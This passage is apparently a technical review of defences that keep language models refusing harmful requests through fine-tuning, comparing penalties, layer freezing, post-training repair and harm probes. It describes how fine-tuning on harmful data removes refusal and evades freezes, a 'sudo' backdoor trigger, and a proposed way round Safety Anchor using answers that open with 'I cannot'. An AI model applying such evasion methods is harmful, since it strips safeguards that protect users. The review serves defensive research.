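Three passes over 2,000 examples, with 32 examples per step, give about 188 steps and nine updates to the penalty strength. The strength starts at 0.1 and could fall to about 0.08 if the gradients always agreed perfectly, or rise to about 0.125 if they were always exactly opposed. With a cosine of −0.2 throughout, it would end at 0.105. The method as tested was therefore close to an ordinary penalty of fixed strength.

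The table compares ordinary fine-tuning with fine-tuning under the penalty. All measures except the refusal rate come from the last layer.

| Measure | Granite Guardian | LlamaGuard | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | 0% → 75% | 15% → 25% | 5% → 20% |
| Safety drift | 48.64 → 30.44 | 45.99 → 38.00 | 17.21 → 17.17 |
| Fisher score | 0.00 → 0.55 | 0.47 → 0.54 | 1.01 → 1.08 |
| CKA with the original | 0.00 → 0.98 | 0.83 → 0.83 | 0.83 → 0.86 |

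The comparison for Granite Guardian, whose recovery looks the most impressive, is unreliable because the exact zeros in the unpenalised run suggest a numerical failure. The penalised model refused 15 of 20 harmful prompts, compared with 17 for the original, so it kept most of its refusals, but we don't know how many a working run without the penalty would have kept. Training with the penalty also uses the same prompts that Hossain and colleagues use to measure drift, CKA and the Fisher score, so those scores don't show that the recovery extends to new prompts.

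WildGuard's result on public test sets is harder to dismiss. With the penalty, 3.6% of attacks succeeded, compared with 17.1% after ordinary fine-tuning and 9.2% for the original model. The penalty lowered the share relative to ordinary fine-tuning on all four sets. Hossain and colleagues attribute this to a sharper boundary between harmful and benign prompts, but the loss does not reward sharpening. The penalty is lowest when the hidden states match the original model's, so it does not train the model to be safer than the original.

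Safety drift at WildGuard's last layer also barely changed, so the penalty probably did not work by holding that layer in place. It might have worked through one of the other measured layers or changed the form of the outputs. In the smaller refusal test, 16 of the penalised model's 20 outputs neither refused nor complied.

No experiment isolates the effect of choosing late layers. The paper lists ablations (tests that remove or change one component at a time) among its contributions but reports none. Testing whether the late layers matter would require at least one more run, with the same penalty on earlier layers. A run with equal weights and a fixed strength would show whether the more complicated parts of the method contribute anything.

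Hossain and colleagues also report no scores on the task the models were trained for. A penalty strong enough to stop a model from learning would also preserve refusals, so the results do not show that their penalty allows useful specialisation.

### The Safety-Direction Penalty

Zhu and colleagues penalise movement along a single direction per layer, their safety direction from compliance to refusal. With $d_\ell$ as the displacement along it and $M$ as the set of penalised layers, the loss is

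$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}+\gamma\,\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{\ell\in M}d_\ell^{\,2}$$

Squaring the displacement penalises movement towards refusal as much as movement away from it. Dividing by the number of layers keeps the penalty's total strength similar when more layers are chosen. The main runs use $\gamma=0.5$.

This method uses harmful prompts only before fine-tuning, to find the safety direction, whereas Hossain and colleagues' method needs them during fine-tuning. It computes the penalty on the reasoning examples. At each step, it runs the same example through the model once with the LoRA additions on and once with them off, and the difference between the two hidden states is the displacement.

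This also protected the model on harmful prompts. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the average displacement on those prompts at layers 15 to 19 went from −7.08 to +0.05. Zhu and colleagues argue that the protection carries over because LoRA makes the same change to the weights for every input. That does not guarantee it, since the same weight change can move different hidden states by different amounts.

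Zhu and colleagues use the earlier CKA measurements to choose which layers to penalise. They start with the band where fine-tuning changed the representations of harmful prompts most relative to those of harmless ones. If the model remains unsafe and representations in later layers are still shifted, they widen the band, but only to neighbouring layers where the representations of harmful prompts changed more than those of harmless ones.

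The table gives the results for each set of penalised layers, with layers numbered from 0. The safety test, SafetyBench, uses multiple-choice questions, and the science test, GPQA, uses graduate-level questions.

| Model | Penalised layers | Harmful prompts it fulfilled | Safety test | Science test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | Original model | 10.0% | 69.1% | 29.7% |
| | None | 20.3% | 57.9% | 28.6% |
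| | 20–21 | 14.3% | 46.0% | 25.0% |
| | 20–26 | 18.7% | 62.8% | 26.8% |
| | 19–32 | 10.0% | 69.6% | 25.9% |
| 7B | Original model | 13.3% | 79.5% | 33.3% |
| | None | 25.3% | 76.5% | 35.7% |
| | 15–19 | 11.3% | 79.4% | 31.3% |
| | 15–23 | 19.3% | 79.1% | 29.9% |

With the penalty on the best set of layers, both models returned to about their original level of safety. The penalty modestly reduced reasoning performance. Both models scored lower on the science test than they did without it, and the 3B model also scored slightly lower than the original on one set of competition mathematics problems, although its scores varied a lot between runs. The 7B model got 15.0% of the same set correct, compared with 10.4% for the original.

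### When displacement remains in later layers

In the 7B model, the penalty on layers 15 to 19 also reduced displacement in the next few layers. Average displacement went from −15.06 to +0.56 at layers 20 to 23, and from −19.30 to −2.66 at layer 24. One would expect this if the later layers had mostly been passing along a change that began earlier.

In the 3B model, by contrast, penalising layers 20 to 26 held those layers in place but did not restore refusal. The average at layers 27 to 35 was −3.01, about the same as the −2.81 without a penalty. Zhu and colleagues call this displacement compensation, meaning that a model held in place at some layers can keep or increase its displacement at others. Safety recovered only when the penalty covered layers 19 to 32, or about 53 to 89% of depth.

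In the clearest example, penalising only layers 20 and 21 made the average absolute displacement in the next five layers 2.8 times as large as without any penalty. A model can therefore satisfy a constraint on a few layers while moving further in others.

The evidence for compensation after penalising layers 20 to 26 is weaker. The averages of −2.81 and −3.01 combine positive and negative values, which partly cancel. If signs are ignored, the average displacement at layers 27 to 35 in Zhu and colleagues' layer-by-layer figures is 5.68 without the penalty and 4.03 with it. At layers 27 to 32, the average fell by more than half, from 2.53 to 1.11, although Zhu and colleagues describe displacement there as unchanged. The penalty therefore also reduced displacement in layers after the ones it targeted, although much of the displacement remained in the last layers.

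More displacement did not always mean more harmful answers either. Penalising two layers left an average displacement of −5.37 at layers 27 to 35, much further from refusal than penalising seven layers did. Yet the model with two penalised layers fulfilled fewer harmful prompts, 14.3% compared with 18.7%. However, it scored much worse on the safety test, so neither model was clearly safer.

When Zhu and colleagues extended the penalty from layers 15–19 to layers 15–23 in the 7B model, the share of harmful prompts that the model fulfilled rose from 11.3% to 19.3%. Three of the four added layers had changed more on harmless prompts than on harmful ones. The researchers suggest that the penalty interfered with ordinary learning in those layers and caused the model to compensate in deeper ones.

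Displacement at layer 24 grew from −2.66 to −5.90, still far smaller than the −19.30 without any penalty. In the last three layers, displacement fell by more than half, from −104.35 to −47.26. So the wider penalty left the late layers closer to their original position overall, but the model became less safe.

Chance differences between training runs could account for some of this. Each configuration had one training run, and changing the strength of the penalty on the 3B model had erratic effects:

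| Penalty strength $\gamma$, layers 19–32 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts the model fulfilled | 7.7% | 10.3% | 18.0% | 10.0% | 9.3% | 13.3% |

Steadily strengthening the constraint should not produce a peak at 0.1. Judging the same answers repeatedly changed the rate by at most 1.3 percentage points, so the peak probably comes from variation in training. If that variation alone can shift the result by 8 points, several runs are needed to confirm that widening the penalty on the 7B model does harm.

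### What the recovered models did

The 3B model's answers make its recovery less reassuring. With the penalty on layers 19 to 32, the judge counted 270 of 300 answers as refusals, but 181 of those were repetitive reasoning loops that eventually refused or ran out of space. In 56 of the loops, the model gave some harmful content first. Only one answer was a short refusal like those the original model normally gives.

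The 7B model returned to ordinary refusals, but the penalty on layers 15 to 19 seems to have worked largely by stopping the model from using its new reasoning style. The penalty cut the share of harmful prompts that led to a thinking trace from 60% to 18%. When the model did write a trace, its answer was still harmful 42% of the time, about as often as before.

This complicates the case that layers 15 to 19 determine whether the model refuses. The penalty may have preserved those layers' role in refusal, or it may have prevented the change in format that usually came before harmful answers. Zhu and colleagues don't report applying the same penalty along a random direction or to five early layers, which would help distinguish a specific effect on refusal from a general slowing of learning.

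Both this study and Hossain and colleagues' used benign training data, so their results concern accidental loss of refusal. They do not show how the penalties would perform if someone deliberately included harmful examples.

### Three other places to intervene

Other researchers have tested defences against harmful training data. T-Vaccine, from Liu and colleagues, prepares selected layers before the customer's fine-tuning begins. Safety Anchor, from Lu and colleagues, constrains the hidden state just before the model computes its token scores. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, by Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), combines a constraint on weights with one on activations.

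All three papers report a harmful score, the share of answers to unseen malicious prompts that a moderation model classifies as unsafe. The scores below are averages from each paper's main tests and are not directly comparable because the models and training data differ.

| Defence | Model | Harmful share of training data | Score without defence | Score with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-Vaccine | Llama 2 7B | 0–40% | 39.5% | 19.8% |
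| Safety Anchor | Llama 3.1 8B | 10% | 70.7% | 5.7% |
| Coupled constraints | Llama 3 8B | 0% | 66.0% | 9.8% |

None of these papers includes an attacker who knew about the defence and adapted to it. The harmful examples were ordinary and were mixed into the training data in fixed proportions.

### T-Vaccine

T-Vaccine builds on an earlier method called Vaccine, which trains a model to give safe answers even when something disturbs its hidden states. Each training step has two passes. The first finds the gradient $g_\ell$ of the safety-training loss with respect to each layer's hidden states. The second adds a disturbance in the direction that raises this loss fastest,

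$$\epsilon_\ell=\rho\,\frac{g_\ell}{\lVert g\rVert}$$

and updates the weights so that the model still gives the safe answer. Here $g$ combines the gradients of all the disturbed layers, and $\rho$ sets the total size of the disturbance.

Vaccine disturbs every layer, whereas T-Vaccine usually picks eight layers at each step and freezes the rest. The probability that it picks a layer is proportional to the size of that layer's gradient on harmful questions with harmful answers, so it tends to pick layers before the last ten. Training fewer layers at once reduced memory use from 34 to 23 gigabytes.

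The average harmful score was 19.8% with T-Vaccine and 28.0% with Vaccine. T-Vaccine's protection weakened as harmful data increased, and its score was 48.3% when 40% of the examples were harmful. With entirely benign data, the score was 0.8% with T-Vaccine and 1.0% with ordinary safety training, so there was almost no harm for T-Vaccine to prevent.

In a separate test of Vaccine, Liu and colleagues varied how many layers they disturbed, counting from the first. The harmful score was lowest, at 14.6%, when they disturbed about 20 of the 32 layers, and rose to 23.8% when they disturbed all 32. They conclude that disturbing the last layers makes the defence worse. This is some evidence against prioritising the late layers, at least for this kind of training.

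The evidence is less clear for T-Vaccine itself. Sampling 17 layers at each step gave a score of 14.2%, slightly better than the 15.0% from sampling eight (lower is better). If disturbing irrelevant layers were very harmful, the larger sample should have performed worse. However, the sampling still favours layers with large gradients.

Vaccine also did much worse in Lu and colleagues' experiments, where its average harmful score was 62.5%, compared with 70.7% for ordinary fine-tuning. They used a different model and did not test T-Vaccine, but the result suggests that protection added before fine-tuning may not withstand a more damaging training run.

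### Coupled weight and activation constraints

Peng and colleagues argue that protecting either weights or activations leaves the other free to change a layer's output. For a layer with weights $W_0$ and input $h_0$, and leaving aside the activation function, a small change in the output is approximately

$$\Delta y\approx W_0\,\Delta h+\Delta W\,h_0$$

Limiting the weight change $\Delta W$ controls only the second term, and limiting the input change $\Delta h$ controls only the first.

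The argument applies to one layer at a time. In the whole model, the hidden states for a given prompt can change only if some weights change, so protecting every weight would also protect every activation. The gap between protecting weights and protecting activations exists because Peng and colleagues constrain only the feed-forward output matrices of intermediate layers.

For each of these matrices, they record its inputs on harmful prompts that the original model refuses. They then restrict updates to directions along which those inputs have almost no component. Such an update $\Delta W$ barely changes the matrix's output on the recorded inputs, because $\Delta W X\approx0$, where $X$ contains the inputs.

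The published algorithm constrains the gradient, but the experiments use AdamW, whose rescaling can turn the update back towards the forbidden directions. Unless the code also constrains the final update, the constraint may be looser in practice than the derivation suggests.

The activation constraint uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents each hidden state with a few active features from a large set. Peng and colleagues select the 100 features they consider most important for safety and penalise changes to them on harmful prompts. The rest of the hidden state can still change.

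The combined method lowered the average harmful score across sentiment classification, news classification and mathematics in all four models tested. After training on benign data, the scores were about 10 to 11% for two Llama models and Gemma 2, and 24% for Mistral. When half the training examples were harmful, Llama 2 still scored 30.8% on one task, compared with 82.0% without the defence.

The ablation supports combining the constraints in some models but not all. These are the average harmful scores over the three tasks:

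| Model | Weights only | Activations only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 14.5% | 19.6% | 12.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 17.1% | 19.0% | 10.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 19.3% | 31.9% | 23.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 17.0% | 20.0% | 10.1% |

For Llama 2 with only the weight constraint, the paper reports an average of 17.8%, but its three task scores average 14.5%. Adding the activation constraint therefore helps only slightly in that model, and in Mistral the weight constraint works better alone than with the activation constraint. These results contradict the claim that both constraints are always necessary. The experiments also don't compare intermediate layers with late ones, so they can't show that the method acts on the best layers.

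### Safety Anchor and the last layer

Safety Anchor penalises changes in the final hidden state at the last token of a few harmful prompts, called anchors:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}+\lambda\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\lVert h_L(x_i;\theta)-h_L(x_i;\theta_0)\rVert^2$$

Here $h_L$ is the hidden state after the last layer and $K$ is the number of anchors, normally eight. Lu and colleagues call $h_L$ a bottleneck because the earlier layers can affect the model's choice of next token only through this vector.

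The defence reduced the harmful score from 70.7% to 5.7% without lowering average performance on the four customer tasks. Even a single anchor reduced the score to about 6% on one task. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the model producing similar final hidden states for different malicious questions. Unseen malicious questions had an average squared distance of 2.5 from an anchor question about making a bomb, compared with 6.8 for harmless examples.

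The harmless examples in that comparison were sentiment-classification prompts, which differ from malicious questions in many ways besides harmfulness. A harmless question about killing a computer process might well lie closer to the anchor than those prompts do. The study's tests of usefulness do not measure whether the defence makes a model refuse such questions.

Lu and colleagues also moved the penalty from layer to layer, a more direct test of the effect of depth than any in the other four studies. The harmful score was 76.8% with the penalty at layer 2, 55.9% at layer 30, and 5.8% at layer 32, the last layer. They argue that when the penalty holds an earlier layer in place, the layers after it can rebuild a harmful answer.

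This resembles the compensation that Zhu and colleagues describe, but the effect is much stronger. A penalty on layers 15 to 19 may have worked in their 7B model because they trained it on reasoning examples, which don't directly train a model to answer harmful requests. Training on harmful examples does, and it reinforces any change that gets around the constraint. Neither study repeated its layer comparison with the other kind of data.

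Success at layer 32 does not mean that refusal originates there. Holding the final hidden state in place preserves the start of a refusal, whichever layer produced it, and models that begin by refusing usually continue.

That also suggests how an attacker who knew about the anchors might get around the defence. They could supply examples whose answers open with "I cannot" and then provide the harmful information. Such examples would be consistent with the penalty on the first token, and the penalty doesn't directly constrain later tokens. Lu and colleagues did test a different attack, a hidden trigger, in which the model learned to give harmful answers only when a prompt ended in "sudo". Safety Anchor reduced the harmful score on those prompts from 65.7% to 4.7%.

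## Freezing the layers that carry refusal

A penalty limits how much training changes the chosen layers, while freezing prevents any change because the provider never updates their weights. If a few middle layers produce refusal, freezing them should preserve it.

Freezing these layers can preserve refusal when only a handful of the training examples are harmful. With 100 harmful examples, it failed in all six models that Lee and colleagues tested, because training the remaining layers was enough to remove refusal.

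### Safely partial-parameter fine-tuning

Li, Yao and colleagues call their version safely partial-parameter fine-tuning, or SPPFT. It freezes the safety layers they identified and trains the rest. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the safety layers are layers 6 to 12, so SPPFT still trains 25 of the 32 layers.

The output of the frozen layers can still change, because the layers before layer 6 keep training. A layer's hidden states are certain to stay the same only if that layer, every layer before it, and the token embeddings are all frozen.

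Li, Yao and colleagues report that SPPFT preserves much more of a model's safety than full fine-tuning does, while maintaining performance and using less computation. Accounts differ on which training data they used. In the abstract of the paper's first version, *Safety Layers of Aligned Large Language Models* (2024), they mention only normal data and "non-malicious backdoor data" (backdoor data teach a model to react to a hidden trigger). Baek's slides on the published version list four kinds of data, one of them harmful. Lee and colleagues say the published tests used backdoor or ordinary instruction data. Li, Yao and colleagues may have added the harmful-data test later, which would explain part of the disagreement.

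### The depth at which refusal returns

Lee and colleagues started with models that had lost their refusals, which they made by fine-tuning six chat models from four families on up to 100 harmful questions with harmful answers. The original models refused 91 to 100% of AdvBench prompts. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, they refused 0 to 6%.

To find out which layers were responsible, the researchers ran the original and fine-tuned models side by side on the same text and, at one chosen layer, replaced the fine-tuned model's hidden states with the original's. Doing this only while the model reads the prompt may affect just the start of the answer, so they repeated it for every new token. They then gave both models each token the patched model produced.

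The layers above the patch receive no input from the fine-tuned model's lower layers, so patching at layer 15 is equivalent to running a hybrid model with the original weights up to layer 15 and the fine-tuned weights after it.

The transition depth is the shallowest tested layer at which the patch restores at least half as many refusals as it does at the last layer. The refusal rate rises abruptly with patching depth. In three training runs of Llama-3.1-8B, it was at most 5% with the patch at layer 12 and 77 to 91% with the patch at layer 15 (Lee and colleagues count layers from 0). The transition was at layer 15 in all three runs and averaged layer 17 in a separate set of runs. Across the six models, it ranged from 47% of depth in Tulu 3 to 81% in Yi 1.5.

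To test whether a patch could produce refusals just by disrupting the model, Lee and colleagues copied in the original model's hidden states for a benign prompt. The refusal rate never exceeded 10%. States from a different harmful prompt restored about half of the refusals at layer 18 and nearly all of them at layer 27.

For Llama, these results are evidence against the late-layer account. Fine-tuning had also changed layers 16 to 31, but those changes alone did not stop the model refusing, so the loss of refusal must have required some change at or below layer 15. The patch does not show which of those lower layers mattered. The depth also depends on the amount of training, and in Llama it rose from 38% after five harmful examples to 53% after 100. These results are all for harmful training data, and benign data may act at other depths.

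### Repeating the training with those layers frozen

Lee and colleagues then returned to the original models, froze every layer up to the transition, and repeated the training on 100 harmful examples. This freeze is stricter than SPPFT's because it covers 18 of Llama's 32 layers and leaves no trainable layers below them. As a control, they froze the same number of layers at the end of the network, because having fewer trainable layers might protect a model regardless of which layers are frozen.

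The table gives the range over three training runs. "Unsafe" is the share of answers that LlamaGuard rated unsafe.

| Model | Frozen layers | Refusal, frozen | Refusal, control | Unsafe, nothing frozen | Unsafe, frozen | Unsafe, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0–17 of 32 | 0–1% | 0% | 94–98% | 89–92% | 96–97% |
| Tulu-3-8B | 0–15 of 32 | 0–3% | 1–4% | 89–94% | 53–74% | 89–92% |
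| OLMo-2-7B | 0–16 of 32 | 0–2% | 6–7% | 84–94% | 49–72% | 84–88% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0–20 of 40 | 0–1% | 0–2% | 89–95% | 23–63% | 89–96% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0–31 of 48 | 0% | 2–7% | 92–98% | 65–84% | 77–89% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 0–39 of 48 | 0–1% | 0–1% | 87–96% | 70–86% | 92–97% |

Freezing did not preserve refusal in any model. In a second set of runs on the five models other than Llama, refusal was again at most 4%. The attack was ordinary training on harmful examples, which removed refusal by changing the layers that weren't frozen, so a careless customer could cause the same damage.

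The share of answers rated unsafe, however, fell in every model when the layers were frozen, most of all in OLMo-2-13B, and mostly changed little in the controls. Lee and colleagues counted an answer as a refusal only if it was fluent and contained a standard phrase such as "I cannot". Across the six models, answers that lacked such a phrase but were rated safe rose from 7% to 30% of the total when the layers were frozen. Two thirds of these answers contained a legal or ethical warning. A typical one repeated the request and then said it was illegal. A refusal rate near zero therefore overstates how much help some of these models gave, though hardly at all for Llama, where about nine answers in ten were still unsafe.

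The published SPPFT bands did no better. Lee and colleagues tested them with full fine-tuning, as SPPFT requires, and compared each with an equally wide band higher up:

| Model | Published band | Refusal, nothing frozen | Refusal, published band frozen | Refusal, other band frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 6–12 | 0–1% | 0–1% | 0% |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 6–14 | 1–13% | 0–10% | 5–14% |
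| gemma-2b-it | 6–11 | 1–9% | 12–19% | 4–15% |
| Phi-3-mini | 11–15 | 1% | 1–5% | 0–3% |

Only Gemma seems to have benefited, and even for Gemma the other band of layers did better in one of the three runs. Lee and colleagues trained these models only on harmful examples, so this doesn't refute the original results on ordinary data.

Freezing a band of middle layers has another weakness, because training can still change the layers below it. When training could change only the first four layers, the refusal rate fell to 32% or less in all six models, and LlamaGuard classified 50 to 95% of the answers as unsafe.

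### Where the damage moved

To see how training had got around the freeze, Lee and colleagues patched the newly trained Llama models too, and varied the number of frozen layers:

| Frozen layers | Transition depth in Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|
| None | Layer 15 |
| 0–5 | Layer 15 |
| 0–11 | Layer 15 or 18 |
| 0–17 | Layer 27 or 28 |
| 0–23 | Layer 29 or 30 |
| 0–27 | Layer 30 or later |

Some of this movement is unavoidable because frozen layers are identical in the original and fine-tuned models. Patching at those layers changes nothing, so if training has removed refusal, the transition must be above them. But with layers 0 to 17 frozen, the transition could still have been at layer 18, and patching at layers 18, 21 and 24 restored almost no refusal.

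Copying hidden states in the opposite direction confirmed the location. When the original model received hidden states from the model trained with layers 0 to 17 frozen, its refusal rate fell from 93–95% to 0% at layer 28. Hidden states from a model fine-tuned on benign data left the rate at 78–85%.

Only Llama showed the large jump. In the other five models, the transition was two to nine layers above the frozen ones. In OLMo-2-7B it was at layer 18 with the freeze, but it was also there in one of the three runs without a freeze. These five models show that training can remove refusal by changing the layers above the frozen ones, but they are weaker evidence that the damage moves far.

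Training sometimes failed to remove refusal when Lee and colleagues froze nearly the whole network. With only the last layer trainable, OLMo-2-7B still refused 66 to 73% of harmful prompts and OLMo-2-13B refused 90 to 96%. None of the larger model's answers in that setting were rated unsafe. With two trainable layers, the 7B model refused 33 to 50% and the 13B model refused 71 to 78%. In the other four models, refusal fell to 13% or less with either one or two trainable layers.

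The reason the OLMo models differ is unclear. The position of the trainable layer seems to matter, because freezing everything except the first layer generally protected them less. But in OLMo-2-13B, that control still left refusal at 58 to 96%. Much of that model's protection may therefore come from training so little of it. The researchers measured how well a model learns its new task only when they froze Llama's layers 0 to 17, so the effect of freezing almost every layer on that learning is unknown.

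### Why restoring and protecting differ

Patching Llama at layer 17 and freezing layers 0 to 17 both produce a model with its original weights in the first 18 layers. The patched model refuses harmful requests and the frozen one does not, so the difference must come from how layers 18 to 31 were trained.

In the unrestricted run, training could make harmful answers likely by changing the lower layers. The upper layers adapted to the altered hidden states they received and did not have to override a normal refusal signal. They still turn that signal into a refusal when a patch restores it. In the frozen run, the upper layers received the normal signal throughout training, so the loss could fall only if they learned to answer in spite of it.

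The residual stream makes it easy for later layers to cancel what a frozen layer adds. Suppose layer 14 adds a component that leads to refusal. Freezing layer 14 guarantees that it keeps adding the component, but layer 27 can learn to add the opposite vector. Freezing layer 14 would not prevent this, even though restoring it would repair a model whose layer 14 was damaged.

The weight changes in Llama fit this explanation. As Lee and colleagues froze more layers, the total weight change fell to 55% of its value in unrestricted fine-tuning, but the average change in each matrix that could still train rose to 1.57 times its unrestricted value.

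Research on editing facts found a similar gap. Causal tracing locates a fact by restoring hidden states and checking where the model's answer recovers. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found that the results did not show which feed-forward layer was best to edit when replacing the fact.

Freezing individual weights runs into the same problem as freezing layers. In *Towards Understanding the Fragility of Multilingual LLMs against Fine-Tuning Attacks*, Poppi, Yong and colleagues (2024) froze the weights most closely tied to safety and trained two models on harmful examples. The damage appeared in entirely different weights, partly because frozen weights can't change, but the new set was about as harmful as the old one. Copying only the old set of changed weights into the original Qwen2 model raised its share of harmful answers in English from 0 to 31.7%, and copying only the new set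 raised it to 30.5%. Li, Su and colleagues suggest that other neurons may similarly take over the function of a frozen region, which would be one reason why safety regions are hard to pin down.

### When freezing helps

With fewer harmful examples, freezing up to the transition did protect some models. Lee and colleagues used a different number for each model, because some lose their refusals sooner than others:

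| Model | Harmful examples | Refusal, nothing frozen | Refusal, frozen | Refusal, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 0–5% | 91–96% | 16–24% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 25 | 10–18% | 95–98% | 30–50% |
| Tulu-3-8B | 25 | 1–5% | 21–52% | 1–5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 25 | 0–2% | 33–60% | 26–35% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 10 | 5–13% | 85–93% | 80–87% |

In Llama and OLMo-2-7B, the freeze kept refusal close to its original level and did far better than the control, so the choice of layers mattered. In Yi, the control worked almost as well, which suggests that having fewer trainable layers was enough. OLMo-2-13B is not included because five or ten harmful examples did not remove its refusals even without the freeze. In Llama, the freeze still protected refusal at ten examples but had failed by 25.

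A provider is more likely to receive a useful dataset with a few harmful examples in it. Lee and colleagues tested this on Llama with 100 training examples. When 5% were harmful, the frozen model refused 74 to 92% of harmful prompts, compared with 0 to 10% without the freeze and 2 to 6% in the control. At 15% the frozen model refused only 8 to 14%, and at 35% at most 4%. The frozen model learned the benign task at every level of contamination, though slightly less well than the unfrozen model.

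Treating 5% as a safe level for larger datasets would be risky. The experiment kept the total at 100 examples, so 5% meant five harmful ones, and the freeze also worked when five harmful examples were the only training data. With a fixed total, the experiment can't show whether the number of harmful examples matters more than their share. If it does, a dataset of 10,000 with 5% harmful content would contain 500 harmful examples, far outside the range that worked.

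There is less evidence on fully benign data. *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (2024) reports that freezing safety-critical neurons while training on Alpaca was effective only with ten training examples and more than half of the neurons frozen.

Freezing looked more useful in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (Kim, Won and colleagues, 2026). They fine-tuned a safety-trained Llama-2-7B on a downstream task and measured its safety against direct harmful requests and three kinds of jailbreak. Its score, where lower is safer, was 53.8 with nothing frozen, 34.0 with 10% of the weights frozen and 18.4 with 50% frozen.

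Kim and colleagues argue that individual weights are the wrong units to freeze, because information about safety is spread across many of them. Their method, WSR-Tune, collects a layer's inputs $H$ on harmful prompts paired with refusals and finds the main directions along which those inputs vary. It then rewrites the weight matrix in terms of these directions:

$$HH^\top=U\Sigma U^\top \qquad\qquad \widetilde W=WU$$

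The columns of $U$ are the directions, in order of importance. Each number in $\widetilde W$ combines a whole row of the original weights, so freezing one number constrains many weights together but still lets them change in other ways. The method freezes the numbers to which the loss on refusals is most sensitive. Freezing 10% of them gave a score of 14.7, better than freezing half of the original weights. Both how a provider divides up the weights and how many it freezes therefore matter. But this comparison used a downstream task, and the results from harmful data suggest that fine-tuning could get around the freeze through the unfrozen directions.

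### Repair after training, and five checks

A provider could instead let training change every layer and repair the model afterwards. *SLDR* (2026) describes a method that scales layers to identify a small set to use in the repair, including both layers that increase refusal when strengthened and layers that reduce it. The method trains an adapter for those layers and applies it only under certain conditions, so the repair does not permanently change the whole model.

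Lee and colleagues tested a simpler repair that removes the two largest components of the weight change in each matrix. It restored refusal to 76–100% in four models. On Llama, however, ordinary differences in training cut the recovery to as little as 35% of the original refusal rate, and an attacker who planned for the repair cut the recovery to zero.

From these failures they derived five checks for any defence that relies on having located a behaviour:

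1. **Test it against someone who knows about it.** Both the layer freeze and the repair ended at 0% refusal in such tests.
2. **Report the range in which it works.** The freeze on Llama held at five harmful examples and failed at 100.
3. **Test it on benign prompts.** One attempted repair restored refusal of harmful prompts to 98%, but the model also refused 66% of plainly benign ones.
4. **Compare it with a matched control.** Another repair projected the weight change onto directions associated with alignment. Against attacks designed to evade repair, it did no better than shrinking the change by the same amount.
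5. **Give the defender a way to notice failure.** A detector that Lee and colleagues set to flag about 5% of harmless fine-tuned models caught only 3 of 14 failed repairs.

The fifth check is also a practical problem for layer freezing. Whether freezing preserves refusal depends on how many harmful examples the customer's data contain, and a provider who could count those examples could remove them.

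## Reading the harm signal after fine-tuning

A provider can let fine-tuning change the model freely, without protecting refusal, and add a separate check for harmful requests. The check is a linear probe that the provider trains on the original model and applies to hidden states in the fine-tuned one. If a request scores above a threshold, the provider's software blocks the answer, whether or not the model would have refused.

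After fine-tuning, such probes still tend to score harmful requests higher than harmless ones. But the old threshold often stops working, and many harmless requests that sound dangerous also score high.

### How much of the signal survives

Training a new probe on the fine-tuned model shows whether the model still represents the difference between harmful and benign requests. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* did this for three models after fine-tuning them on 300 harmful examples. Attacks then succeeded 97 to 98% of the time on one set of harmful prompts, yet the new probes in the late layers still had an AUROC above 0.97. Zhu and colleagues also used new probes and found that harm recognition survived training on reasoning data.

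A frozen probe keeps the weights and threshold it had on the original model. This is a harder test, and it shows whether a provider could reuse the probe unchanged. Lee and colleagues applied frozen probes to their six chat models after fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples. Across 72 cases (four depths and three training runs per model), the probes' AUROC ranged from 0.750 to 0.995, and they beat a bag-of-words classifier in 67 cases.

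Those probes were trained and tested on the same 400 prompts, which probably inflates the results. On new prompts in Llama-3.1-8B, their AUROC ranged from 0.824 to 0.942. A classifier that used only the words scored 0.813, just below the bottom of that range.

Cao and colleagues tested frozen probes on their 138 models fine-tuned on benign data, at the last token of the request and the last token of the chat template. They measured separation as the difference between the average scores for harmful and harmless requests, divided by the spread of the scores. The table gives medians except where it states a limit. "Weakened" means compliance with harmful requests rose by at least ten percentage points.

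| Measure | Last token of the request | Last token of the template |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest AUROC in any fine-tuned model | 0.999 | 0.981 |
| Share of original separation, refusal not weakened | 1.01 | 0.87 |
| Share of original separation, refusal weakened | 1.03 | 0.38 |
| Harmful requests missed at the old threshold, refusal weakened | At most 3% | 39% |

At the end of the request, the probe worked as well as before, even in a model that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. At the end of the template, harmful requests moved towards the harmless ones, which stayed where they were. The harmful requests that a model complied with had moved furthest. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that the end of the request reflects harmfulness and the end of the template reflects whether the model will refuse.

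In the models with weakened refusals, the last third of the layers had lost the most separation at the end of the template but none at the end of the request. Benign fine-tuning therefore doesn't erase the harm signal from late layers at every token position.

### Reusing a probe after a rotation

A frozen probe can work even when the direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts has rotated considerably. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* trained probes on four base models using XSTest prompts, then applied them to two successors of each model, the developer's chat model and a distilled model trained on 800,000 examples prepared with DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model.

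The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one turned by 17 to 35 degrees. The probe's AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on XSTest prompt types it had not seen in training, and by −0.015 to +0.053 on OR-Bench prompts.

Simple geometry explains much of this. Suppose the safe and unsafe prompts form two round clouds with equal spread, with their centres $d'$ spreads apart. If the probe's direction is at an angle $\theta$ to the line between the centres, then

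$$\text{AUROC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{d'\cos\theta}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

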